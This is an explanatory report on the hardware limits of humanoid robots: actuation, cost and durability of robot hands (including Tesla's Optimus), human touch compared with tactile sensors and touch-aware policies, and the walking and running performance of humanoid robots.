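Friedrich calculates that raising the voltage from 12 to 48 volts cuts the current to a quarter and the heat lost in the wires to a sixteenth. The higher voltage doesn't reduce the heat that a motor's own coils produce at a given torque.

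### Four ways to drive a finger

**Motors in the forearm.** Many robot hands copy the human arrangement, with motors in the forearm pulling cables that act as tendons. This keeps the fingers slim and the hand light, and the forearm has room for bigger motors. But a cable, like a muscle, can only pull. Full control of a finger with *n* degrees of freedom therefore takes at least *n* + 1 cables, with the extra one keeping the others taut. If every joint has an opposing pair, it takes 2*n*. Five fingers with four degrees of freedom each need at least 25 cables, or 40 with opposing pairs.

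The tendons that move the fingers all have to cross the wrist. When the wrist bends, their paths change length, which moves the fingers unless the controller corrects for it. Fixing the wrist in place would be a poor solution. Fabisch and colleagues cite research on artificial hands in which a flexible wrist mattered more than dexterous fingers.

Cables also rub. A cable that bends around guides on its way to the finger loses part of its pull:

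pull at the finger = pull at the motor × *e*^(−*μθ*)

Here *μ* is the coefficient of friction and *θ* is the total angle of the bends, in radians. If *μ* is 0.1 and the bends add up to half a turn, 73% of the motor's pull reaches the finger. When an object pushes the finger back, friction acts in the other direction, and the tension at the finger can reach 137% of the tension at the motor. The motor's effort is therefore a poor guide to how hard the finger is pressing. Cables also stretch and break, and replacing one means threading it through the hand again.

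**Motors in the hand.** Motors in the palm or fingers can drive the joints through gears or rigid links. This design is stiffer and more precise than one with cables, and it needs less maintenance. But it makes the hand heavier, the gear teeth have some play between them, and a hard collision can break the gears.

Some robot hands have fewer motors than joints. In a simple version, one motor pulls a cable that runs past every joint in a finger. The finger closes from the knuckle until it touches the object, and then the outer joints keep curling around it. This lets the finger adapt to an apple or a bottle without any calculation. The three-fingered BarrettHand has eight degrees of freedom but four motors. Such hands tend to be lighter, cheaper and easier to control, but they can't position each joint separately, which makes it hard to turn a key or a pen within the grasp.

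Some robot hands use few or no gears. With a gear ratio below about 10:1, an outside force moves the finger easily, and the motor's current shows how hard the finger is pressing, so the finger needs no separate force sensor. One hand from Carnegie Mellon University has no gear reduction. But without gears to multiply torque, a strong grip requires large motors, and few of those fit in a hand.

### What current hands can do

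The number of joints is no longer the main difference between robot and human hands. The Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered research hand with tendons, has 24 degrees of freedom, 20 of them controllable. The SharpaWave, from the Singapore company Sharpa, is about the size of a human hand and has 22 driven degrees of freedom, according to the Korean news report *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시* (박, 2026).

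In 2024, Tesla doubled the degrees of freedom in the hand of its humanoid robot, Optimus, from 11 to 22, and put the hand's actuators in the forearm. Such counts are not always comparable, because some include the wrist. Tom's Hardware describes the 22 as four in each finger plus two in the wrist, which leaves 20 for the hand itself.

Robot hands fall short more clearly on force. Communications of the ACM reports that current research hands exert a few dozen newtons per fingertip, while people can exert 70 to 100 newtons in common pinch grips. Fabisch and colleagues find that dexterous robot hands often have to give up force. Most chores, though, need less than a person's maximum. Two fingertips each pressing with force *F* can hold up a weight of 2*μF*, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. With rubbery fingertips (*μ* of about 0.5) and 30 newtons of force, that is about 3 kg, enough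 for a full saucepan if the grip doesn't twist. The same hand might still be unable to open a tight jar lid.

Robot hands are also slow at fine work. In a standard clinical test, people place and remove pegs 7 mm wide within seconds, while many controlled robot tests use objects measured in centimetres. The difference could just as easily come from how the hand is controlled as from the hand itself.

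Poor durability is harder to attribute to control. A hand that closes every five seconds through an eight-hour shift closes 5,760 times a day, or about 1.4 million times in a 250-day working year. Cheaper robot hands typically don't last long enough for industrial use, according to *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3.

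The parts of a robot hand wear in different ways. Tendons fray where they rub. Some robot fingers use compact strain-wave gears, which contain a thin metal ring that flexes as it turns and eventually fatigues. Bezold and colleagues tested walking humanoids and found significant wear and heat build-up in the actuators. The wear noticeably reduced the robots' precision and dexterity. This finding is about the robots' actuators in general, so it doesn't show how much of the damage was in the hands.

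Kitchens expose a robot hand to water, grease and flour. Seals can keep them out, but a seal at every finger joint adds friction and takes up space that the motors need. Moisture also makes some touch sensors drift. People, by contrast, can wash their hands after cooking, and small cuts in their skin heal.

### Tesla's trouble with hands

Tesla's Optimus is the most public example of a humanoid delayed by its hands. Chief executive Elon Musk has moved its targets several times (Morris, *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*, 2024; heise online, *Optimus Bot*; Lambert, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, 2026; Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

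| Date of statement | Target |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | Robots at work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use in 2025, and hopefully high production for other companies in 2026 |
| March 2025 | 5,000 robots in 2025 |
| October 2026 | First deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 |
| December 2026 | Useful robots, made at scale, around the last quarter of 2027 |

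The technology publication The Information first reported that Tesla had dropped the goal of 5,000 robots, and that problems with the hands had forced design changes. Its sources were anonymous, but Musk later said on an earnings call in autumn 2025 that the hand and forearm were harder to develop than the rest of the robot combined, at least electrically and mechanically.

The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that production later rose roughly tenfold over a few months of 2026. According to its account, as relayed by Gil (2026) in *Tesla Wants to Build 20,000 Optimus Robots a Week*, Tesla made several hundred robots a week in August, and workers had to manually fit more than 100 screws and other small parts into each hand and forearm. At the target of 20,000 robots a week, with two hands each, workers would have to fit more than four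 million parts a week.

The finished hands were not durable enough for sustained use, and some touch sensors were unreliable. Tesla has developed a replaceable "sensing glove" that holds the touch sensors, so a failed sensor does not require replacing the whole hand. The company plans to add it to next year's model.

On Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, an Optimus engineer named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware and said its custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk agreed, saying that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant wear, even though they can't heal as skin does. He added that the whole robot must not wear out after a month of use. According to a Chinese report on the call, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), most of the robot's electromechanical design was settling by then, and the hand was the hardest remaining part.

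A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so these admissions are good evidence that the hands are a real obstacle. They are weaker evidence that the hands alone caused the delay, because Musk also said that the AI needed work, and The Information's sources said that Optimus took several days to learn a basic task. Even with perfect hands, Optimus would still need separate training for each job.

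In early December, Tesla's British branch posted a video in which an Optimus hand assembles a watch, picks up a raspberry and adds a card to a house of cards. 박 thinks it is a concept video, and the hand's specifications are unknown. The video is little evidence of how well a production hand performs and none of how long one lasts.

### What hands cost

Bezold and colleagues added up the price of the hardware in a cheap, a medium and an expensive humanoid robot, using 2026 European prices for small orders. Hands were the most expensive element. Motors, gears and bearings were another major cost, the battery was a small one, and cameras and other sensors outside the hands cost the least. The study shows the shares in a bar chart without percentages.

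The most sophisticated hands, with about 24 degrees of freedom, cost more than $70,000 each. A pair would make up more than half the hardware cost of any robot on the chart, whose scale ends at $250,000. Tesla plans to sell a complete Optimus for $20,000. 박 reports that the market research firm TrendForce expects hands to account for 20% to 30% of humanoid hardware costs in the long run.

In a press release about its study *Hardware for humanoid robots* (2026), Fraunhofer IPA calls flexible hands the biggest bottleneck. The study's cost comparison probably exaggerates the hands' share of the robot's cost. Bezold and colleagues priced hands as finished products, including the manufacturer's assembly costs and profit, but priced most of the robot as separate components, without assembly costs. Mass production could also make hands much cheaper.

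The bottleneck described in the press release is also mainly cost and durability, a narrower problem than a limit on what robots can do. Bezold and colleagues attribute humanoids' lack of full autonomy primarily to a lack of data and the "immense training effort" required. On their account, better hands would make humanoids cheaper and longer-lasting, but the robots would still need a great deal of training.

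Replacing a robot's worn-out hands may cost more than buying the original pair. In 2025 the Chinese outlet LatePost quoted a Tesla supply-chain source as saying that Optimus hands lasted about six weeks in parcel-sorting training and cost more than $6,000 each, according to a summary by Particle News. This is a single anonymous claim about an earlier design. If it was right, and both hands wore out at the same rate, one robot would have needed more than $100,000 in hands a year, about five times the robot's planned price.

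### Learning with hands that break

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries many variations of a movement, receives a score for each, and gradually favours the ones that score well. Most early attempts fail because the fingers jam against the table, close on nothing or squeeze too hard. A million attempts of ten seconds each would take one robot 116 days without a break. If its hands lasted six weeks, it would need two replacement pairs to finish.

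Fragile hands also restrict what a robot can try. Engineers protect an expensive hand by limiting its force and speed and by keeping it from hitting things. But people often use contact with their surroundings to handle objects. To pick up a flat object such as a coin, for example, they often slide it to the edge of the table first. A robot that must avoid touching the table can't learn to do this.

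Wear also makes what a robot has learned less reliable. As a tendon stretches, the same command moves the finger to a slightly different position, so a grasp that worked in the first week may miss in the fifth. Replacing the hand changes how the fingers respond to commands again.

Simulated hands never break, and a computer can run thousands of them at once. But policies that do well in simulation do worse on physical hands, partly because friction and soft contact are hard to simulate accurately. Real hands therefore still need some practice, though less than they would without simulation.

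Some designers now build hands to survive the collisions that come with trial and error. Fabisch and colleagues recommend prioritising robustness and softness over copying the human hand's fingers and joints, partly because a robot with a tougher hand can learn from more contact. Tesla has no fleet of robots collecting data as its cars do, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. How much they learn will depend partly on how many hours of practice their hands can withstand.

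## What skin senses and what touch sensors measure

To hold an egg without dropping or breaking it, a person has to know how hard their fingers are pressing and whether the egg has begun to slip. People get this information from their skin and muscles, and some robots get it from tactile sensors. The best tactile sensors pick up finer detail than a human fingertip, but they usually cover only small patches of the hand, and many are slow or wear out quickly.

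### Four kinds of touch receptor

About 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the palm side of each hand, out of roughly 230,000 for the whole body, according to *Tactile innervation densities across the whole body* (Corniani and Saal, 2020). Around 1,000 of the hand's fibres start in each fingertip, although some estimates are twice as high. A single fibre can branch to dozens of nerve endings, so the 17,000 figure is not a count of receptors, although people often describe it as one.

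The fibres come in four types, which scientists usually name after the nerve endings they probably serve. Frequencies are in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

| Nerve ending | Share of fibres | What it responds to | Frequencies | Fibres per cm², fingertip and palm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkel cells | 25% | Steady pressure, edges and shapes | 0 to 5 Hz | 70 and 10 |
| Meissner corpuscles | 43% | Movement of the skin, such as the start of a slip | 5 to 50 Hz | 141 and 25 |
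| Ruffini endings | 19% | Sideways stretching of the skin | Mostly steady stretch | 12 and 12 |
| Pacinian corpuscles | 13% | Vibration, including vibration that travels through a tool | 40 to 500 Hz | 25 and 10 |

All four types contribute when someone unlocks a door. The Meissner fibres fire as the key first dents the skin. The Merkel fibres keep firing while the key presses, and fire hardest when its edge crosses the small patch of skin they serve. The Ruffini fibres respond to the sideways pull on the skin as the key turns, and the Pacinian fibres fire when the key's tip knocks against the lock. *Tactile sensory coding in the glabrous skin of the human hand* (Johansson and Vallbo, 1983) reports that at 100 to 300 Hz, a movement of one micrometre, a thousandth of a millimetre, can trigger a Pacinian fibre.

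More than half of the fibres, the Meissner and Pacinian ones, fire only when the stimulus changes and stop under steady pressure. Sources disagree about the Ruffini endings. Fabisch and colleagues list them at 100 to 500 Hz, but Johansson and Vallbo recorded fibres that fire regularly under a constant load and respond less to change.

Proprioception depends mainly on sensors deeper in the body. Muscle spindles measure a muscle's length and how it stretches, and Golgi tendon organs measure how hard it pulls. The skin helps too. In Johansson and Vallbo's data, 94% of the Ruffini fibres responded when the hand's joints moved, even with nothing touching the skin.

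The sensors that measure a robot's joint angles are a good substitute for muscle spindles. Tendon organs are harder to replace because high-ratio gears make a motor's current a poor guide to the force on the joint (Zhang and Deng, 2026, in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*).

### How touch controls grip

Suppose someone holds a 300-gram cup between finger and thumb, and the coefficient of friction is 0.5. Each fingertip must press with at least 3 newtons or the cup will slide. People usually press only 10% to 40% harder than the minimum, which here means 3.3 to 4.2 newtons. That saves effort and keeps them from crushing a paper cup, but it leaves only a small margin against slipping.

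People can keep the margin small because their skin measures how slippery the cup is. When a fingertip touches a smooth surface, small areas of skin creep sideways even though the grip holds. This excites the Meissner fibres, and the person grips harder within about a tenth of a second. In *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues (2021) slid a transparent surface across people's fingertips and filmed the skin through it while recording from single nerve fibres. Every type of fibre responded to slipping.

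When an object slips, a reflex tightens the fingers within about 75 milliseconds. Zhang and Deng note that this is faster than any correction based on sight. Even a cup that came free would fall less than 3 cm in that time.

But 75 milliseconds is too slow for a hand that only reacts, so the brain also predicts what the skin should feel and when. When someone lifts a milk carton they wrongly think is full, they pull too hard and it leaves the table early. Pacinian fibres signal the lift-off before the brain expects it, and the person curbs the movement about a tenth of a second later, after the carton has already jerked upwards.

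### People without touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the same task takes her about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick a match out of the box, gives up on one that has fallen on the table, and struggles to turn the one she eventually picks up. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles. The films show only one person, but larger tests have found similar effects. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* (Miall, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which an anaesthetic numbed ten people's fingertips and seven of them dropped an object they would normally have held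 on to.

A few people have permanently lost both touch and proprioception, while their muscles and motor nerves still work. One of them took about 14 minutes to fill a board with grooved pegs, ten times as long as other people. Miall and colleagues asked three such people to lift 20 objects, including a pencil, a marble and a tennis ball. In the trials they analysed, the three reached more slowly and opened their hands wider than usual. They often straightened unused fingers or folded them into the palm, perhaps to keep them out of the way and in view. All three rated only two of the 18 everyday tasks on a questionnaire as easy.

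One of the three, known as IW, lost these senses at 19 after an infection. He now rates most of the 18 tasks as easy, but only because he has found other ways of doing them. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference*, a study of how IW moves, reports that he has to watch and think about every action, including sitting. A head cold can send him to bed because he cannot move if he cannot think. Another man, GO, had hands that were nearly useless in daily life. He could tap his fingers and press with a chosen force, but *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* reports that he lost these abilities after about 30 seconds without sight.

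A person can learn some hand skills without a sense of touch. *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control* (Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues, 2021) describes tests on a 40-year-old woman born without any sense of touch. She can write and draw, though she holds the pen in her fist and struggles with everyday hand tasks.

These cases suggest that a numb robot hand can do a great deal, though slowly and with much effort, if its controller can see and is good enough. A robot has an advantage over IW because its joint sensors keep working in the dark, but IW has a human brain and soft fingers.

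### How touch sensors work

One kind of tactile sensor, the **capacitive sensor**, has two conducting layers with a soft insulator between them. Pressing on it brings the layers closer together, which increases the electric charge they hold at a given voltage. Water or nearby metal can also change the reading.

A **piezoresistive sensor** contains a material whose electrical resistance changes when something squeezes it. These sensors are thin and cheap, and *TacO* (2026), a comparison of tactile sensors, notes that they can be attached to a gripper with just tape or glue. According to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), their low cost has made them the main type in mass-produced humanoid hands. But their readings can vary from pad to pad. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a replacement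 pad gave different readings from the original when nothing was touching it. A policy trained on one pad may therefore misinterpret the readings from another.

A **piezoelectric sensor** produces a voltage when something bends or squeezes it. The voltage fades under constant pressure (*Tactile Robotics*, 2025), so the sensor can detect a tap or a slip but not whether the robot is still holding a cup. One cheap version, the contact microphone, is a disc under the surface of the fingertip, where it is protected from wear. It picks up rapid vibration but cannot locate a contact or measure its force directly.

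A **magnetic sensor** has small magnets or magnetic particles in a layer of rubber, and a chip underneath that measures the magnetic field. Pushing the rubber down or sideways changes the field, so the sensor can measure force in all three directions. The electronics are separate from the rubber, which makes a worn surface easy to replace. Other magnetic fields can ruin the readings, including those from the magnets in a robot hand's motors.

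The most detailed sensors put a camera behind a soft gel. An object pressing on the gel deforms it, and software works out the shape of the contact from the picture. If the gel has markings, sideways forces shift them, so the camera can detect those forces too. The camera needs space behind the gel, which makes these sensors bulky and hard to fit on the curved surfaces of a hand. The gel also scratches and tears.

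Zhang and Deng conclude that no single family of sensors matches skin on resolution, speed and force at once. Skin itself uses more than one kind of nerve ending, so a good robot fingertip may need two or three kinds of sensor.

### Fingertips and sensors compared

Camera-based fingertips can measure details of 30 to 100 micrometres, while people's two-point discrimination is about 2.8 to 3.5 millimetres, according to Communications of the ACM. The two figures come from different tests, so the ratio between them, 28 to 117, doesn't reliably show how much sharper the sensors are. In a two-point test, an examiner touches the skin with one or two points and the person says how many they feel. The result is the smallest gap at which two contacts still feel separate. The camera figure is the size of the smallest bump or groove that software can reconstruct from a picture of the fingertip's gel.

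A fairer comparison might use the finest detail that Merkel fibres can resolve, which Fabisch and colleagues put at about half a millimetre. Camera sensors would still resolve detail 5 to 17 times finer. People also feel finer detail when they stroke a surface, because fine texture makes the skin vibrate and the Pacinian fibres respond to tiny vibrations.

The force figures for people and sensors are also hard to compare because they measure different things. The smallest change that a person pressing with 1 newton can notice is about 0.16 newtons. A good camera-based fingertip, under favourable conditions, estimates forces between 0.03 and 0.8 newtons with a typical error of about 0.026 newtons. Still, these figures give no reason to think that robots drop things because their best sensors measure gentle forces too crudely.

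Skin has a clearer lead in speed. To record a vibration, a sensor must take more than two readings per cycle. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second can therefore represent vibrations only below 15 Hz, while the Pacinian corpuscles respond from 40 to 500 Hz. Faster vibrations can appear in the recording as slower ones. At 30 pictures a second, a 100 Hz buzz looks like a 10 Hz wobble, so the robot may mistake a slip for a gentle movement.

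Covering the whole Pacinian range takes more than 1,000 readings a second. Contact microphones are fast enough. *Detection and Ranging of Transient Extrinsic Contacts* (2026) also describes researchers detecting slips with small motion sensors in the fingertips. Event cameras, which record changes in brightness rather than whole pictures, speed up gel sensors, but they are expensive and bulky. Grids of pressure sensors often have intermediate speeds. Yang and colleagues read theirs about 99 times a second, enough to measure vibrations up to nearly 50 Hz, which covers the Meissner range but very little of the Pacinian range.

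Poor durability was the worst weakness of camera-based fingertips, but it has improved. Cottrell and Tippur (2026), in *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation*, covered the gel with a thin, tough plastic film and put the sensing part in a replaceable cartridge. A machine pressed a probe into nine of these fingertips 45 times a minute with 39 newtons of force, about the weight of 4 kg. All nine still worked when the tests ended after five to eight days.

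If the machine ran without a break, it made 324,000 presses in five days. A robot hand that closes every five seconds would take 56 eight-hour shifts to reach that number. Cottrell and Tippur report that their design lasted more than a hundred times longer than existing sensors in such tests. A fingertip that lasted only a hundredth as long would fail partway through the first shift, although few chores involve pressing this hard on one spot. The tests did not include hot pans or dishwater.

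### Covering the whole hand

*The Role of Touch* (2025) reports that robot hands often have touch sensors only on the fingertips, and that researchers have largely overlooked which other parts of the hand matter most. People feel with far more of the hand. Someone carrying a heavy pan, for example, feels the handle along the fingers and across the palm.

Wiring is one reason for the gap. If each of 17,000 measuring points had its own wire, the bundle would have to cross the wrist alongside the power cables and any tendons. Designers can reduce the number of wires by arranging the points in a grid. A grid of 32 by 16 has 512 points but needs only 48 wires, one for each row and column. The electronics must then read the points in turn. Reading 17,000 points 1,000 times a second would take 17 million measurements a second for each hand, and the chips that make them take up space and produce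 heat. Nerve fibres can send signals at the same time, and many send them only when something changes.

Whole-hand sensing is possible in a laboratory. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* describes F-TAC Hand, which has touch sensors over 70% of its surface with a resolution of 0.1 millimetres. That resolution gives 10,000 sensing points per square centimetre, compared with about 250 nerve fibres per square centimetre at a human fingertip. In 600 trials with real objects, the hand performed significantly better with touch than without it. Another project, Sparsh-skin, trained software to interpret signals from magnetic sensors on a robot hand's fingertips, finger segments and palm, and improved on earlier work by more than 41%.

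A robot may need far fewer than 17,000 sensing points. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* suggests that coarse sensing over a wide area may be enough to keep a grip stable or turn an object, while detecting slips and inserting small parts require fine detail. Making durable skin for a whole hand is still an open problem, according to *Communications of the ACM*. The skin has to bend with every joint, and a knife or a hot pan can damage any part of it.

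### Robots with and without touch

Yang and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute tested whether touch helps a robot by comparing policies with and without it, keeping everything else the same. They used a robot arm whose gripper had a cheap pressure pad on each finger, and trained the policies for each task on about 200 successful demonstrations. All the policies could use two cameras that viewed the scene from outside, and some also had a wrist camera, touch, or both. The table gives the success rates for three tasks, with 60 attempts in each case.

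| Task | Outside cameras only | With touch | With wrist camera | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 81.7% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 15.0% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7% | 71.7% | 46.7% | 65.0% |

Touch helped more than a wrist camera in all three tasks, though the difference for the plug was too small to rule out chance. The advantage in the bag task makes sense, since no camera could see the marker inside. In the wiping task, touch mainly helped the robot pick up the eraser, which it did in 48 of 60 attempts instead of 23. Touch also raised success at putting a straw through a lid from 43.3% to 65%, even though the robot had a wrist camera and could see the hole. It made no difference to placing a rigid block in a box, where the robot succeeded 60% of the time with or without touch.

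This is strong evidence that missing touch can limit a robot, because the arm, gripper, demonstrations and type of policy stayed the same. The study covers only one robot, one kind of sensor and one training run per policy, so the exact percentages could differ with other setups. More than half of the attempts to insert the plug still failed with touch alone, and half failed with both touch and a wrist camera.

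General-purpose AI models can also use touch. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) gave OpenAI's model images from touch sensors along with its camera view. The model's success rate rose from 30% to 90% at pulling out a key, from 60% to 100% at inserting an object into a hole, and from 80% to 100% at lifting a can. In the key task, the touch images showed the contact deforming at its edge. The model eased off its twist and began to pull only once the contact was round again. These results come from tasks where touch helped, so they overstate the average benefit.

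A robot can also use touch to detect that it has failed. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot had to pick up a transparent tube that its cameras could barely see. Without touch, it missed the tube and never tried again. When it had touch, it detected that its fingers had closed on nothing and made another attempt.

*ContactBench 1.0* (2026) tested two policies that used both vision and touch on four everyday tasks, including turning a doorknob. They did no better than similar policies without touch in success rate, progress, force or speed. Sometimes the sensor had fine enough resolution but gave the policy no signal to respond to, because the contact happened outside the small area it covered on the inside of the fingertip.

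### Making use of the signal

A robot can also waste a useful touch signal. Yang and colleagues recorded touch about 99 times a second, but their policy used only the reading nearest in time to each of its steps. It also processed the pressure maps with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The large gains in their experiment therefore came from a fairly crude use of touch.

Many policies also react too slowly. According to Zhang and Deng, they often plan half a second to two seconds of movement at a time and don't use new information until they have carried out a set part of that plan. A cup in free fall drops more than a metre in half a second. Better sensors will not prevent the fall unless a faster, lower-level controller responds when the cup slips.

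Predicting touch helps robots, as it helps people. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) trained a policy to predict what its touch sensors would measure next. The policy succeeded in 70% of attempts across five tasks, compared with 42% when it had the same touch signals but made no predictions, and 26% when it had neither. Adding prediction therefore improved the success rate more than adding touch signals alone, although there were only ten attempts per task.

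Training data made an even bigger difference. On three of the tasks (turning a page, screwing in a light bulb and flipping a switch), the policy never succeeded when trained only on robot demonstrations. Adding 500 recordings of people doing the tasks, with touch data, raised its success rate to 29%, and adding 1,000 raised it to 84%. Such recordings are scarce because, as Brooks notes, people have no tradition of storing touch the way they store sound and pictures.

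Touch data used in training may help a robot that later works without touch sensors. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) used touch data to train a policy that then relied on vision alone. In simulation, the policy inserted a tube in 92% of attempts and lifted a can in 85%. Under altered camera conditions, those figures fell to 58% and 64%. A robot trained this way would not need fragile touch sensors in operation, but it would have no touch readings to use when its camera images were unreliable.

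On balance, the sensing element is no longer the main obstacle at a single fingertip, except in jobs that need fine detail, high speed and a long working life all at once. Coverage is still a hardware problem, because a policy gets no touch data from a palm without sensors, however well it is trained. Where robot hands do have sensors, the largest gains now seem likely to come from faster reactions, better prediction and more recordings of touch.

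## Walking, energy, falls and wear

A household robot has to carry its arms and hands to the sink, stay upright on the way, and keep working for years. In 2024 Burden and colleagues judged that animals ran far better than robots. They concluded that the robots' parts were mostly good enough, but that engineers had not yet learned to combine them. Humanoid robots have since beaten the fastest human runners, so the comparison with animals is partly out of date.

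### Animals and robots compared part by part

Burden and colleagues compared running animals and robots by range (how far they can go unaided), agility (how well they speed up, turn and jump) and robustness (how well they cope with rough ground, heavy loads and injury). Animals did better on all three. To find out why, they divided a runner into five subsystems and compared representative animals and machines on each. They considered only technology that some animal or robot already uses to run, which excluded spider silk and nuclear reactors. The table gives the main figures from Burden's supplement.

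| Subsystem | Measure | Animals | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Useful energy stored (kWh per kg) | 6.7 | 0.2 (battery), 2.7 (petrol) |
| Power | Power delivered (kW per kg) | 1.2 | 10.9 (battery), 0.2 (petrol engine) |
| Frame | Strength for its density (kPa m³ per kg) | Under 90 | 516 (carbon fibre) |
| Actuation | Peak torque (Nm per kg) | 6–133 | 14–164 |
| Sensing | Light sensors | 100 million | 100 million |
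| Sensing | Strain sensors | 100–10,000 | About 10 |
| Control | Signal delay, as a share of one limb swing | 0.4% | 0.0005% |
| Control | Neurons, real or artificial | 1 million–86 billion | 10,000–1 million |

Carbon fibre makes a stiffer and stronger leg than bone of the same weight, although bone is very good at stopping cracks from spreading. A robot's strain gauges can detect far smaller stretches than nerve endings can, but animals have many more sensors, spread through the whole body. The neuron count is the weakest comparison, because it covers only artificial networks that imitate the electrical spikes of nerve cells, and because nobody knows how many neurons an animal needs to run. Some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400.

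Animals therefore have better fuel, more sensors and bigger brains, while robots have better frames and faster wiring. To judge whether these differences explain why animals are more agile and robust, Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg with the best of both: fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles, sensors everywhere, fast cables and an enormous brain. They suspected that engineers could not make it match a real animal, even in a simulation with unbreakable legs, ideal motors and almost unlimited computing power. If they are right, the main problem is how engineers combine and control the parts.

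This argument rests on a guess, because Burden and colleagues did not run the simulation. Their conclusion also covers both the body's design and the policy that controls it. It counts against blaming any single component, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining problem is mechanical and how much is software.

They name four obstacles to better integration:

- **Measurement.** Engineers lack agreed measures of agility and robustness, so they can't easily tell whether a new design is an improvement.
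- **Trade-offs.** Improving one part can make another perform worse. A bigger battery stores more energy, for example, but the legs have to carry it.
- **Emergence.** Combined parts can behave in ways that none of them does alone. Adding a spring to a motor with high-ratio gears, for instance, makes the joint both strong and yielding.
- **Too many combinations.** With ten options for each of 20 features, there are 10²⁰ possible designs. A computer that tested a million a second would need about three million years.

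Burden and colleagues recommend perfecting small groups of parts, such as a joint with its motor, spring, sensors and basic controller, before building robots from them. Measurement has since improved a little. iXBT.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes a new international standard for testing walking robots' speed and how well they handle stairs, slopes and obstacles.

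### Faster than people on a track

In 2025, only 6 of the 21 robots in Beijing's first humanoid half-marathon finished, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The winner took 2 hours and 40 minutes. A year later, more than 100 teams entered, and Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won and beat the human world record. In August 2026, Tiangong Ultra, from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, beat two more records at the World Humanoid Robot Games. ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) and Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) report its times.

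| Distance | Robot | Robot's time | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | Tiangong Ultra | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | Tiangong Ultra | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| Half-marathon | Lightning | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

Lightning steered itself, as did about 40% of the robots in the race. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds under remote control, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). The rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, so its adjusted time was 57 minutes and 59 seconds.

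The half-marathon course included slopes of up to 8%, 100 metres of climbing and 22 turns (Zhou (2026), in *Letter from China*). The organisers counted more than ten types of terrain, but the examples in Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) are flat roads, slopes, curves and narrow sections. Robots and people ran in separate lanes. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) reports that the robots' course had been mapped and rehearsed, and that support crews followed the robots. In the final sprint Lightning hit a barricade and fell, and it finished only after staff helped it (China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* (2026)).

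Stopping was also a problem in the 100 metres. Several robots, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line. Some gave off sparks, and staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers. Almost all the runners left on stretchers.

Burden and colleagues wrote that animals were faster than robots of every size. Humans are no longer faster on a prepared track, though a cheetah still runs more than twice as fast as Tiangong Ultra. Their conclusions about agility and robustness have held up better. Neither the half-marathon nor the sprints included mud, snow, rubble or dense vegetation, where they found animals had a larger lead. A person who ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes could also cross a crowded market without a map, but these races are no evidence that Lightning could.

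The reasons given for the faster times fit the argument about integration. Alan Fern, who trains two-legged robots at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that the improvement came from engineering and investment rather than a scientific advance. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, pointed to cooling. Motors could already power short sprints but overheated over long distances, so Honor adapted a liquid cooling system from its phones. The Tiangong team's robot won the half-marathon in 2025 in 2 hours and 40 minutes and ran it this year in 1 hour and 15 minutes. An engineer on the team credited better control, communication and perception.

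Ding's conclusion that hardware is no longer the limit seems right for running on roads, but it doesn't follow for housework. Lightning has huge motors at its hips and knees, light shins and feet, and small arms just big enough to balance it. This is one of Burden and colleagues' trade-offs, since arms built for balance are unlikely to be much use for lifting a full saucepan.

The Games also included less athletic events, such as bricklaying, sorting books and picking up beans with tweezers. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers these the better test of usefulness. A robot can do well in a sprint if everything goes as planned, but when a package shifts unexpectedly, it has to detect the problem and recover without help.

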